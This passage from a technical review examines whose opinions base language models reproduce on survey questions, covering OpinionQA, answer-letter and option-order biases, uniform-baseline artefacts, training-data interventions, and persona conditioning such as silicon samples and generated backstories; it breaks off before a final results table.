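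In both experiments, the training text expressed its writers' own politics. Chu, Andreas and colleagues instead trained on journalism and tried to predict the views of its audience in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023). They adapted BERT, another model that fills in missing words, to one week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. The week came just before a Pew survey that asked people for their main news source. The adapted model filled the gap in sentences such as "Requiring most businesses other than grocery stores and pharmacies to close is ___".

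After BERT was adapted to an outlet's coverage, the probability it gave each answer, relative to its probability before the adaptation, correlated with the share of that outlet's audience who chose the answer (r = 0.46). Without any adaptation, BERT's correlation was 0.27. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those shares. It also doesn't show whether the coverage formed the audience's opinions, since people choose outlets that suit them. This matters for interpreting a base model's survey answers because the people who write a text and the people whose opinions it resembles can be different groups.

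More recent interventions have used post-trained models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on economic material and then asking it the OpinionQA questions. The original model's alignment score was 0.047 higher for Democrats than for Republicans. Training on left-leaning material widened this gap to 0.072, while balanced material narrowed it to 0.034. After the left-leaning training, the model's score fell slightly for Democrats (from 0.709 to 0.701) and more for Republicans (from 0.662 to 0.628). The wider gap therefore does not show that the model adopted Democratic opinions, since it moved away from both parties.

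Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, trained models on either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia from the company xAI. They used 52,304 articles that appear in both, so the source changed but the subjects did not. Before this training, the models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones. Depending on the corpus, the training could largely erase that difference or reverse it. The study measured how models treat the people they debate with, which may not change in the same way as their survey answers. The experiments still leave little doubt that training text affects political output, but they provide much less evidence of how large the effect would be if a developer changed the original corpus of a current base model.

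### Authors that are language models

Some of the authors are now AI assistants. Web text includes their output, as in Grokipedia, and developers generate more of it themselves. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, cite reports from the Kimi team, Nvidia and others as evidence that laboratories already generate synthetic text on the scale of pretraining. The Olmo 3 base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues surveyed also had instruction data in their midtraining, so they had some practice at following requests before the survey.

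A small amount of such text can have a large effect on a survey, because assistant transcripts consist largely of questions and answers. Suppose they make up 1% of a corpus, and that a transcript is 50 times as likely as any other document to contain a question laid out like the one in the survey. By Bayes' rule, the weight on an assistant is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 50}{0.01 \times 50 + 0.99 \times 1} = 0.34$$

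Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant would answer yes to the minimum-wage question with probability 0.7, and the human authors together with probability 0.48. If the assistant has a third of the weight, the model's probability of yes is about 0.55, and a third of the weight behind that answer belongs to an author outside any reference population. The interview format probably reduces this problem, because people conducted and transcribed interviews long before there were chatbots. A bare question followed by "Answer" is more prone to it.

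Text from late in training may influence a model's answers more than its volume would suggest. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in OLMo 2's answers to moral questions with documents in the model's training data. Most matches came from the large web collection used in pretraining, but answers in languages other than English matched text from later stages more often. Although a shared phrase does not prove that a document produced the answer, this pattern suggests that curated late-stage text could strongly shape the views a model expresses in a language with few web pages.

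Anyone can search Olmo 3's published training data for these authors, but for many other models only the company can. *What Carries Forward?* points out that access to a model's weights does not ensure access to its training data, so a researcher who downloads a model labelled "base" may be unable to find out how many assistants it learned from.

### Opinions from several decades

A poll measures opinion in a particular week, whereas a corpus mixes text from many years. Suppose support for a policy was 40% in 2005, 50% in 2015 and 70% in 2025, and 10%, 30% and 60% of the relevant text comes from around those years, respectively. A model that blends the three periods in these proportions would estimate support at 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.61, or 61%. This is well below the 2025 figure but close to the result of a poll around 2020, if opinion moved steadily. The model could therefore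 closely match an old survey without representing the people of that year.

Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison has a mismatch of this kind. The Pew answers they use date from 2019, but the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025. They leave open whether the models reproduce the opinions of one era or a blend of several.

Models pick up differences between periods. Feng and colleagues divided their partisan collections at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president, and trained separate models on the earlier and the later text. In most cases the model trained on later text ended up further from the political centre. Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, in which training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. The model seems to have treated the old names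 as evidence of a nineteenth-century speaker. Context can therefore reveal when an author was writing, although many survey questions contain no clue to the period.

Jiang and colleagues and Chu and colleagues dealt with the problem by choosing training text that ended when their surveys began, but the models they adapted had already been trained on older writing. BERT's original training text contained no news from 2020, so Chu and colleagues' unadapted version is a small example of a model tested against a survey later than its cut-off. They attribute its weak correlation with opinion about the pandemic to Wikipedia articles on earlier epidemics. A stricter test would train otherwise identical models on text up to different years and compare each with polls from several dates. If period matters as much as the example above assumes, each model should best fit the polls from its own period.

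### One consistent author among many

Minder and colleagues added a single persona with fixed values to ordinary pretraining documents, so that an assistant could later take its values from that persona instead of from the mix of people who write on the internet. They started with 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3. A classifier marked 5.5% of this text as harmful, and the researchers selected all the documents marked harmful plus an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of documents in total. Another language model, guided by a written list of principles (a constitution), inserted a short first-person comment into each selected document about the text up to that point. A special marker for the assistant preceded every comment. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text.

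The researchers trained several versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. One had comments throughout pretraining, one had them only in the final stage, one had none, and one had none and also learned nothing from the harmful documents. All received the same post-training, in which the assistant expressed the persona's values. The researchers then tested them on moral dilemmas that neither training stage had targeted. Among 16 values, the model with comments throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the models without early comments ranked learning and creativity highest. The model with comments throughout also chose the risky or deceptive option 18 percentage points less often than the model with no comments, and 19 points less often than the model with comments only in the final stage. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, these differences were about 2 and 4 points.

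Removing the harmful documents, which amounted to ten times as much text, did not produce the same change in values. This makes sense in terms of the mixture, because the few comments always came after the same marker, so that marker should put nearly all the weight on one author. The deleted documents had come from many authors in many contexts. Writing the comments in the first person also mattered. In trials with the smaller model, third-person comments left it about as good at following the constitution as a model with no comments.

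The comparison between early and late comments is harder to explain with a formula that only counts text. The two models learned from exactly the same tokens in a different order, yet ended up with different values. Starting weights must therefore depend on when an author's text appears in training as well as on how much of it there is.

The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training that matched the persona, and it disappeared when Minder and colleagues used ordinary assistant answers instead. But some of the persona's content came from pretraining alone. After the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with early comments still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the model without comments never cited it.

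All of these tests used post-trained models, and the largest model was small by current standards. The tests do not measure how the base model would answer an opinion poll. If the mixture account is right, a survey question without the marker should give the persona very little weight, and the answer should still come mainly from the many writers in Dolma 3.

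## Whose opinions does a base model match when given only the question?

A survey question on its own gives little information about who is answering, so the mixture account predicts that a base model's default answer will resemble the views of the people who wrote most of its training text. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA to find out whose views a model's answers resemble. It contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls from 2017 to 2021, on subjects from guns and privacy to family life. Pew recorded its respondents' demographic traits, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of the whole American sample and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

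Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models: OpenAI's GPT-3 versions ada (350 million parameters) and davinci (175 billion), and AI21's J1-Grande (17 billion) and J1-Jumbo (178 billion). The other five were post-trained. The companies published few details, and the researchers warn that J1-Grande may have had some instruction training. They gave each model the question and its lettered options in Pew's order, then read the answer from the token probabilities.

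### Small differences between groups

All four base models matched moderates better than any other ideological group, and people with family incomes below $30,000 better than any richer group. Among religious groups, Protestants, Catholics and people who described their religion as "nothing in particular" ranked at or near the top. OpenAI's post-trained models instead tended to match people who were liberal, well educated and wealthier. The table gives alignment scores for three of the models.

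| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The differences between groups are small for the base models. Among ideological groups, davinci matches moderates best and the very liberal worst, and the two scores differ by 0.024. On a question with four options, that corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of 0.072, the distance produced when about 7% of a group move their answers by one option. For text-davinci-003, the gap between its best and worst matches is 0.060, two and a half times as large.

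Each of the 60 groups resembled the full American sample more than any of the nine models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Oddly, ada scored higher than davinci with every group, although davinci has 500 times as many parameters. If the score measured how well a model had learned the opinions in its training text, davinci should have done better.

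Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble each other because they all learned from snapshots of the internet and so mimic similar groups of writers. For OpenAI's post-trained models, they point to the people who rated answers during training, who were mostly young and college-educated. They add that OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated answers for the models it sold, so the resemblance between those models and the known raters can't confirm the explanation.

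The conjecture about writers is a short version of the mixture account, but it fits some of the results badly. Among educational groups, the base models matched people who had not finished high school best or nearly best, and postgraduates worst. Yet people who had not finished high school seem unlikely to have written most of the text on the internet. The models also matched moderates best, which is not what one would expect from corpora with about twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

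### Topics, steering and refusals

If a model expressed the views of one stable population, one might expect the same groups to match it best on most topics. For each demographic trait, Santurkar and colleagues found the group that each model matched best overall, then counted the share of topics on which that group was still the best match. The average share was 0.56 to 0.62 for base models and 0.39 to 0.58 for post-trained models. Picking groups at random would give about 0.24 if the average covers all twelve traits in the data. The base models are thus more consistent than chance, but a different group matches best on roughly four topics in ten. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which lean liberal overall, matched conservatives best on religion.

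The researchers also tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They gave the group's identity as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description or as an instruction to pretend, and for each question they kept whichever version produced the closest match. This favours steering, because the best of three attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the added text doesn't help. Most models improved modestly, with ada the exception, but none of the differences between groups disappeared. Even when the context named the group to represent, davinci still matched moderates (0.860) better than conservatives (0.845) or liberals (0.828).

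Prompts with no information about the speaker had a similar effect. When the researchers told the model only to read the question carefully and select one option, davinci's score for people aged 18 to 29 rose from 0.796 to 0.837. Adding an example of the format raised it to 0.844. Santurkar and colleagues describe this test as using the same 500 questions, but the starting score is almost identical to davinci's score on all 1,498, so part of the rise may come from a change of questions. If even half of the rise comes from the instruction, it moves the score about as much as the gap between moderates and the very liberal. Some of the apparent success of steering may then come from making the task clearer.

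The human respondents refused to answer 1.5% of the time, while the base models gave the refusal option between 13% and 21% of the probability they put on the answer letters. A model that spread its probability evenly over four answers and a refusal would give the refusal 20%. This suggests that the base models treated "refused" as one more letter on the list.

Text-davinci-003 erred in the opposite direction, putting more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions. One such option was approval of Joe Biden. People in any group disagree to some extent, so Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with sharpened versions of each group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most popular answer. Its answers were much closer to those of the sharpened liberals and moderates than to those of the real ones. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a similar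 concentration of answers when a model chose one option for each simulated respondent and the respondents were described by a single trait, such as gender. Most answers fell on one option, and many options received none.

### A census with very even answers

In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the base models' matches that doesn't involve the people who wrote the training text. They put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 language models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. The questions ask for facts such as a person's sex, marital status, health insurance and income. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

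Factual questions are useful here because we know roughly how the answers should be distributed. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, but the great majority answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. A model that represented any plausible population should therefore split its probability almost evenly on the first question and put most of it on "no" for the second. The base models spread their probability to a similar degree on both. How evenly they spread it depended much more on the model's size than on the question, with larger models giving more even answers.

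Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the letters were responsible. To check, they presented each question with its answers in every possible order, while keeping the letters themselves in alphabetical order, and measured how far the average probability of "A" exceeded its fair share:

$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{P}(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of options. Each answer appears next to the letter "A" equally often, so a model whose choices depended only on what the answers meant would have zero bias. All the models had a substantial bias. It was especially strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, which often gave nearly the same letter whatever the question. Post-trained models were about as biased as base models.

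In further experiments on base models, an option's letter and its position in the list both affected the answer, but the letter usually had more effect, particularly in small models. The researchers guessed that this was because "A" is a common first word in English sentences, so they replaced the letter "B" with "I", which is even more common. The small models then preferred "I". Labelling the options with letters closer in frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the preference for particular letters but increased the preference for particular positions.

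Survey researchers usually deal with order effects by varying the order of the answers and averaging the results, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did the same. They used up to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six answers, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models, where each query costs money. After averaging, the base models' answers had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever the model's size, which means they were almost indistinguishable from the uniform baseline. Wording the questions in the second person, mentioning the survey by name or setting the question out as an interview made little difference.

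### What averaging over orders can hide

Suppose that a model always gives the first letter a probability of 0.55, and the other three 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, without regard to what the answers say. Over all possible orders, each answer appears next to each letter equally often, and so each ends up with an average of

$$\frac{0.55 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10}{4} = 0.25$$

A model that responds only to answer letters will always look uniform after averaging, but it is harder to determine whether other models could look uniform too.

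On a yes-or-no question, a model might favour yes by 4 to 1 based on content, while the letter "A" multiplies the odds of the answer beside it by 3. With yes as option A, the odds of yes are 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. With yes as option B, they are 4 to 3, or 0.57. The average is 0.75, fairly close to the 0.80 that the content alone would give. If the letter instead multiplied the odds by 1,000, the probability of yes would be almost 1 as option A and 0.004 as option B, for an average of 0.50. That average would not show the model's preference for yes, even though the preference is as strong as before. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would recover the 4 to 1 in both cases, provided that the letter multiplies the odds by a constant factor.

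A uniform average is therefore weak evidence about small models that choose one letter overwhelmingly often, but much stronger evidence about large models. The large models' answers were often close to uniform before any averaging, so no strong letter preference could have hidden a strong opinion. In those cases, at least, the lettered question drew out very little about the American population.

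### How an even answer comes to resemble moderates

The uniform baseline is closer to some groups than to others, because the groups differ in how evenly they divide. Consider two groups and a question with four ordered options:

| | A | B | C | D | Normalised entropy | Alignment with the uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Group Q | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

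The Wasserstein distance from the uniform baseline is 0.25 for group P and 0.90 for group Q, which gives the scores in the last column. A researcher who scored the uniform baseline on this question would report that it represents group P. If group P also divided more evenly than group Q on most other questions, the researcher would report the same result for the whole survey.

With another common measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, the link to entropy is exact. The divergence of a group's distribution $H$ from the uniform distribution $U$ is

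$$KL(H \parallel U) = \log N \,\big(1 - h(H)\big)$$

where $h(H)$ is the group's normalised entropy. The right-hand side depends only on the group and the number of options. Entropy isn't quite the whole story for Wasserstein distance, which also depends on where the answers fall. A group that splits evenly between the two middle options has a distance of 0.5 from the uniform baseline, while one that splits evenly between the first two has a distance of 1, although both have an entropy of 0.5. Groups whose answers balance around the middle of the scale have an advantage either way.

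When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues went back to the OpinionQA surveys, they found that each model's alignment score with a group rose roughly in a straight line with the entropy of the group's answers. Santurkar and colleagues had found that the base models were closest to low earners, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. These groups' answers were also the closest to uniform among the income, ideology and religion groups. People aged 65 or over and widowed people, whom all the models had matched poorly, had the least even answers among the age and marital-status groups. Every model in the new analysis was closer to the uniform baseline than to any of the 60 groups. The same held on about 2,300 questions from two international surveys, with countries in place of demographic groups.

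The explanation accounts for much of OpinionQA with few assumptions. Base models from two companies resemble each other because they all spread their answers almost evenly across the options. The best-matching group changes from topic to topic because different groups are divided on different topics. People who left school early can match a model well without having written much of its training text. The mixture account can also accommodate these facts, but for several of them it needs a separate assumption about who wrote the training text.

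A sharp answer produces the reverse pattern. If a model puts all its probability on option A, it scores 0.58 with group P and 0.80 with group Q, because Q mostly agrees on A. So a change from even to sharp answers can alter which groups a model appears to represent, and text-davinci-003's answers are much sharper than davinci's. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent shift towards liberal and wealthy groups after post-training could also be a by-product of the way models answer, though their evidence for that part of OpinionQA is weaker.

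### What survives a change of order

Santurkar and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They repeated their analysis with the options in a random order, and report that the ranking of the models and the groups they matched stayed largely the same. They used one random order per question for all nine models, whereas the later procedure averaged each model's answers over many orders.

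For the base models, a stable ranking does not rule out the uniform explanation. An almost uniform answer hardly depends on the order of the options, so moderates would stay on top under that explanation too. A model that always answered "A" could also pass the test. Under a random order, "A" is equally likely to stand for any of the four positions on the original scale, so its expected distance is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 from a person who chose an end option and (1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1 from a person who chose a middle option. Such a model would appear to represent whichever group chose the middle options most often, which could plausibly be moderates.

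The detailed scores from the repeated analysis are more revealing than the overall ranking.

| Group | davinci, Pew's order | davinci, random order | text-davinci-003, Pew's order | text-davinci-003, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
| Democrat | 0.781 | 0.784 | 0.718 | 0.703 |
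| Republican | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Which party the two very large base models, davinci and J1-Jumbo, matched better depended on the order of the answer options. Davinci matched Democrats better than Republicans by 0.012 when the options were in Pew's order, but matched Republicans better by 0.003 when the order was random. J1-Jumbo went from a Democratic advantage of 0.009 to a Republican advantage of 0.004.

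Text-davinci-003 matched liberals better than moderates, and Democrats better than Republicans, in both versions, and the gap between the parties grew from 0.039 to 0.047. A simple preference for even answers would have put moderates first, and a preference for particular letters should largely cancel out over 1,498 questions in random order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not rerun OpenAI's models on these opinion surveys because the queries would have exceeded their budget. They also found three post-trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, whose scores did not follow the groups' entropy when the options stayed in their usual order. The liberal lean of OpenAI's post-trained models therefore looks real, at least in multiple-choice answers, though the base models' answers may not represent a real population.

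One reasonable objection to shuffling the answer options is that a scrambled scale is odder than the one Pew's respondents saw, and a model might do worse on it for that reason alone. The respondents saw the options in a sensible order, from "a great deal" to "none at all", and people are also sensitive to order. This could explain why most of the models' scores fell slightly, but davinci's scores rose with every group in the table. It also would not explain why models split their answers about evenly on a question such as whether someone gave birth in the past year, where the true split is lopsided.

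### Later tests of letters and wording

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested whether models react to survey wording as people do. They took Pew questions from OpinionQA, changed them in ways known to affect human answers, and sampled 50 valid answer letters from each model for each version of a question. Three of their nine models were base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The other six were post-trained and included the chat versions of those three, so readers can compare each base model with its chat version.

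In one set of 40 question pairs, the second version reversed the first, so a person with a settled opinion who answered no to the first should answer yes to the second. For instance, someone who opposes limits on voting would say no when asked whether voting is a privilege that can be limited if citizens don't meet some requirements, and yes when asked whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. Tjuatja and colleagues subtracted the percentage of yeses on the second version from the percentage of noes on the first. The result should be near zero for a consistent respondent and −100 for one who always chooses option A, which is yes in both versions.

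| Llama 2 model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −60 | −7 |
| 13 billion parameters | −55 | −7 |
| 70 billion parameters | −42 | 4 |

None of the chat models' figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. The base models' figures are what we would expect from models that often choose the first option or the word "yes", whichever opinion it expresses. The test can't distinguish between these two tendencies, and the paired wordings are not exact opposites, but a real population with views on voting would not contradict itself this much.

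Reversing the order of the options on 271 other questions moved the 7-billion-parameter base model by 25 percentage points on the study's measure, the 13-billion-parameter one by 46, and the largest by only 5. Larger size evidently makes a base model less sensitive to option order, though it helps less with reversed wording. The chat models were not better in every respect, since typing errors, which people tend to read past, generally affected them more than they affected the base models.

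Tjuatja and colleagues also recorded how often a model produced a usable letter. To collect 50 valid answers, they needed on average about 7,000 single-token samples from the smallest Llama 2 base model, 5,700 from the next and 2,200 from the largest. That is about 1 valid answer in 140 samples for the smallest and 1 in 45 for the largest, although a few difficult questions may have raised the averages. OpenAI's and AI21's older models had put at least 30% of their probability on the letters. If the letters hold only 1 or 2% of the probability, dividing by their total still gives a distribution that sums to 1, but it describes only a tiny fraction of what the model would have written. The rest of its text might contain opinions that the letters don't show.

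Reading free-text answers could reveal those opinions, because it uses the whole continuation instead of a single letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models' lettered answers did not always match what they wrote in free text. The census study tested only lettered questions, so it doesn't show that a base model's responses contain no information about people's opinions.

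Order effects remain common in more recent work, most of which uses post-trained models. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine language models in over 167,000 simulated interviews with questions from the World Values Survey. All nine favoured the last option, whereas the census study had found a bias towards "A", so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the models and the format. Larger models were generally more robust. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also found a preference for later options in Phi-3-mini-Instruct, a small post-trained model. Reversing the response scale moved the model's average answer by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), which used models fine-tuned to simulate people, reordering the options could greatly change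 the distribution of answers.

Even a much stronger post-trained model can misrepresent public opinion for reasons other than option order. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave personas played by GPT-6-sol the original options from surveys of human respondents. On seven questions, the simulated populations' answers differed from those of the real populations by an average of 31 percentage points with the options in their original order and 33 with them shuffled. On a housing question, 98.8% of the personas put one proposal in their top two, compared with 33.7% of people. The personas agreed with each other too much, an error more like text-davinci-003's than a base model's. Given these errors, progress in post-trained models can't be taken as evidence that base models now answer lettered questions well. The largest base models in these tests, davinci and J1-Jumbo,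 are several years old, so their results may not carry over to newer ones.

### What a default answer can establish

An alignment score can't show that a base model represents a group unless it is compared with the uniform baseline's score for the same group. Suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. It scores 0.92 with group P from the earlier example and 0.87 with group Q, while the uniform baseline scores 0.92 with P and 0.70 with Q. The model therefore matches P no better than an even guess does, but it closes more than half of the distance between an even guess and Q. The group with the highest score can thus differ from the group for which the model improves most on the baseline.

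A match better than the baseline would not show what caused it. Two groups can hold similar opinions for different reasons, and a model that learned from one will also match the other. A model could match low earners on questions about the economy because it learned from their forum posts, because it learned from journalists who interviewed them, or by coincidence. Only experiments that change the training text can separate these possibilities.

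An even spread of probability across the options is ambiguous too. On a question that divides the country, it may come from an equal mix of authors with firm, opposing views. It may also mean that the model failed to connect the option letters with their answers. Or the model may have treated the question as a test item whose correct answer can't be worked out from the context. In that case, an even spread is a sensible prediction of how the document continues, but it doesn't measure anyone's opinion.

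Questions to which nearly everyone gives the same answer can help separate these cases. A model that is balancing authors with opposite views should give an even answer only where people are evenly divided. The census study included several questions with lopsided human answers, and the base models answered those evenly too. A balance of real respondents can't explain that, since nowhere near half of them would have given birth in the past year. For those models and that format, the better explanation is that the models failed to use the content of the options, or that the context looked like a test.

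Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models fill in the whole census questionnaire, with each answer added to the context before the next question. This might have shown that a respondent's answers fit together, even though the answers to each question looked uniform on their own. They generated 100,000 completed questionnaires for most models and trained a classifier to tell them from real ones. It was right more than 90% of the time for every model, so the simulated respondents as a whole did not resemble Americans. But implausible rates of births or military service could have been enough for the classifier to succeed. Testing whether a respondent's answers fit together would require correcting those rates first, then checking, for instance, whether simulated people who report no job also tend to report low incomes.

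## How far can the context choose the speaker?

Conditioning means adding context that states or implies who is speaking. On the mixture account, this should shift the author weights towards people who would write that text. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3 in *Out of One, Many*. They turned the records of thousands of American survey respondents into short first-person descriptions, or backstories, and had the model answer once in place of each respondent. They call the result a silicon sample.

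Argyle and colleagues argue that GPT-3 contains many biases, each characteristic of some part of the population, and that the right context can bring out any of them. Most discussions had treated bias as a single property of a model, such as a lean to the left. Argyle and colleagues use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances found in a range of human groups. They don't claim that a backstory makes the model answer as one particular person would.

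### Replacing the model's population

A silicon sample is meant to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. If $B$ is a backstory and $V$ a vote, the model's overall vote is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\, P_{\text{model}}(B)$$

Argyle and colleagues replace $P_{\text{model}}(B)$ with the frequency of each backstory in a representative survey. In terms of the mixture account, the researcher sets the weights between groups, and the model supplies the answers within each group. The correction works only if the model has learned $P(V \mid B)$ well, and Argyle and colleagues propose four criteria for judging whether it has:

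- People can't tell the model's responses from human ones.
- People can infer key facts about the backstory from the responses.
- The responses follow naturally from the context in form, tone and content.
- The responses reproduce the relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour found in human data.

They set no pass mark for any of these, and instead ask for repeated evidence across surveys and groups.

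Their first study covered the first two criteria. Using backstories of people who had taken an earlier survey, GPT-3 wrote four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans, as those people had done. The researchers then showed 7,675 human and generated texts to 2,873 people, who judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the generated ones to be human. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of human lists and 52.2% of generated ones, where chance would give 33%. The party guesses are more informative because a list of four words is too short to contain many errors that would reveal a machine wrote it. They suggest that the backstories affected GPT-3's answers, though somewhat less than real writers' politics affected theirs.

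The second study used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Each backstory listed up to ten facts about the speaker, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about whom the speaker had voted for.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, respondents | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 0.90 |
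| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 | 0.94 |

The correlation is tetrachoric, a version for variables with two values, and compares each respondent's vote with the candidate to whom GPT-3 gave the higher probability. The 2020 result is notable because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But high overall agreement is weak evidence that the model used anything in the backstories besides party. The backstories included party and ideology, and a rule based only on party would also predict most partisans' votes. That rule would fail for pure independents, the one group whose votes GPT-3 did not match well, though Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists find these voters hard to predict too.

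In the third study, GPT-3 received a respondent's real answers to 11 questions, formatted as an interview, and predicted the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The values from the model and the survey differed by 0.026 on average, and associations that were weak in the survey were also weak in the model's data. This is their best evidence for the fourth criterion. But each pair consisted of a generated answer and a real one, so the study doesn't show whether several generated answers would fit together.

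### Life stories written by the model

A list of ten facts still fits a great many people. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow the range of possible speakers with longer narratives written by base models. They prompted the model with "Tell me about yourself" and sampled about 10,000 life stories. In one, a person in their sixties recalls that they went to school hungry and that their mother spent their allowance on roses. Such a story gives age and class directly, and its tone and choice of detail may also imply attitudes that no questionnaire covers.

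The stories come from the model, so they add no new information about Americans. If $s$ stands for a life story and $c$ for the request, then

$$\sum_s p(s \mid c)\, p(y \mid s, c) = p(y \mid c)$$

If the survey question itself carries no evidence about the speaker, the answers, averaged over enough stories, return to the mixture the model already had for documents of this kind. To get a different population, the researcher has to choose among the stories. Moon and colleagues therefore asked the model demographic questions several times after each story to estimate how likely the narrator was to be, say, a woman over 65. They then paired each real respondent with a story whose narrator probably had the same traits, and added the respondent's traits to the story.

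They tested two base models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys. The table gives average Wasserstein distances from the human answers. The last row compares random halves of the human sample with each other, which shows how much distance comes from sampling alone.

| Context | Llama: food and medicine | Llama: politics | Llama: AI | Mixtral: food and medicine | Mixtral: politics | Mixtral: AI |
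|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography listing traits | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Traits as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Life story written for given traits | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| Free life story, best match | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Half the humans against the other half | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

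With Llama, freely written stories did best in all three surveys, but the gain was small. They reduced the error above the human floor by 4% to 14% compared with the better of the two short descriptions. With Mixtral, a plain biography beat both kinds of story in the politics survey and beat freely written stories in the AI survey.

Moon and colleagues report improvements of up to 18% in reproducing answer distributions and 27% in consistency. The same two figures appear in their comparison of good matching with random matching, which gave the model one person's life story and an unrelated person's traits. With random matching, Llama's distance on the first survey was 0.270, worse than with either short description and no story. A long context therefore helps only if its parts plausibly describe the same person.

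Later work has made the stories longer. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) reports that a single request could not reliably produce long narratives, so it uses a multi-turn interview instead, which another language model checks for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026) offers the method as a research platform, with interview questions taken from the American Voices Project, a collection of interviews with Americans about their lives.

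### Training on survey answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, left the context short and changed the model's parameters instead. Their dataset, SubPOP, combines 3,362 survey questions with the answers of 22 American groups. For each training question $q$ and group $g$, the model saw both and learned to reproduce the whole distribution of the group's answers. The training minimised the average of

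$$D_{KL}\big(p_H(\cdot \mid q, g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, g)\big)$$

where $p_H$ is the human distribution and $p_\theta$ the model's. This penalty is large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many members of the group chose.

Suh and colleagues tested four base models on the contentious OpinionQA questions before and after this training. None of the questions came from the surveys used in training. The distances are averages over all questions and groups.

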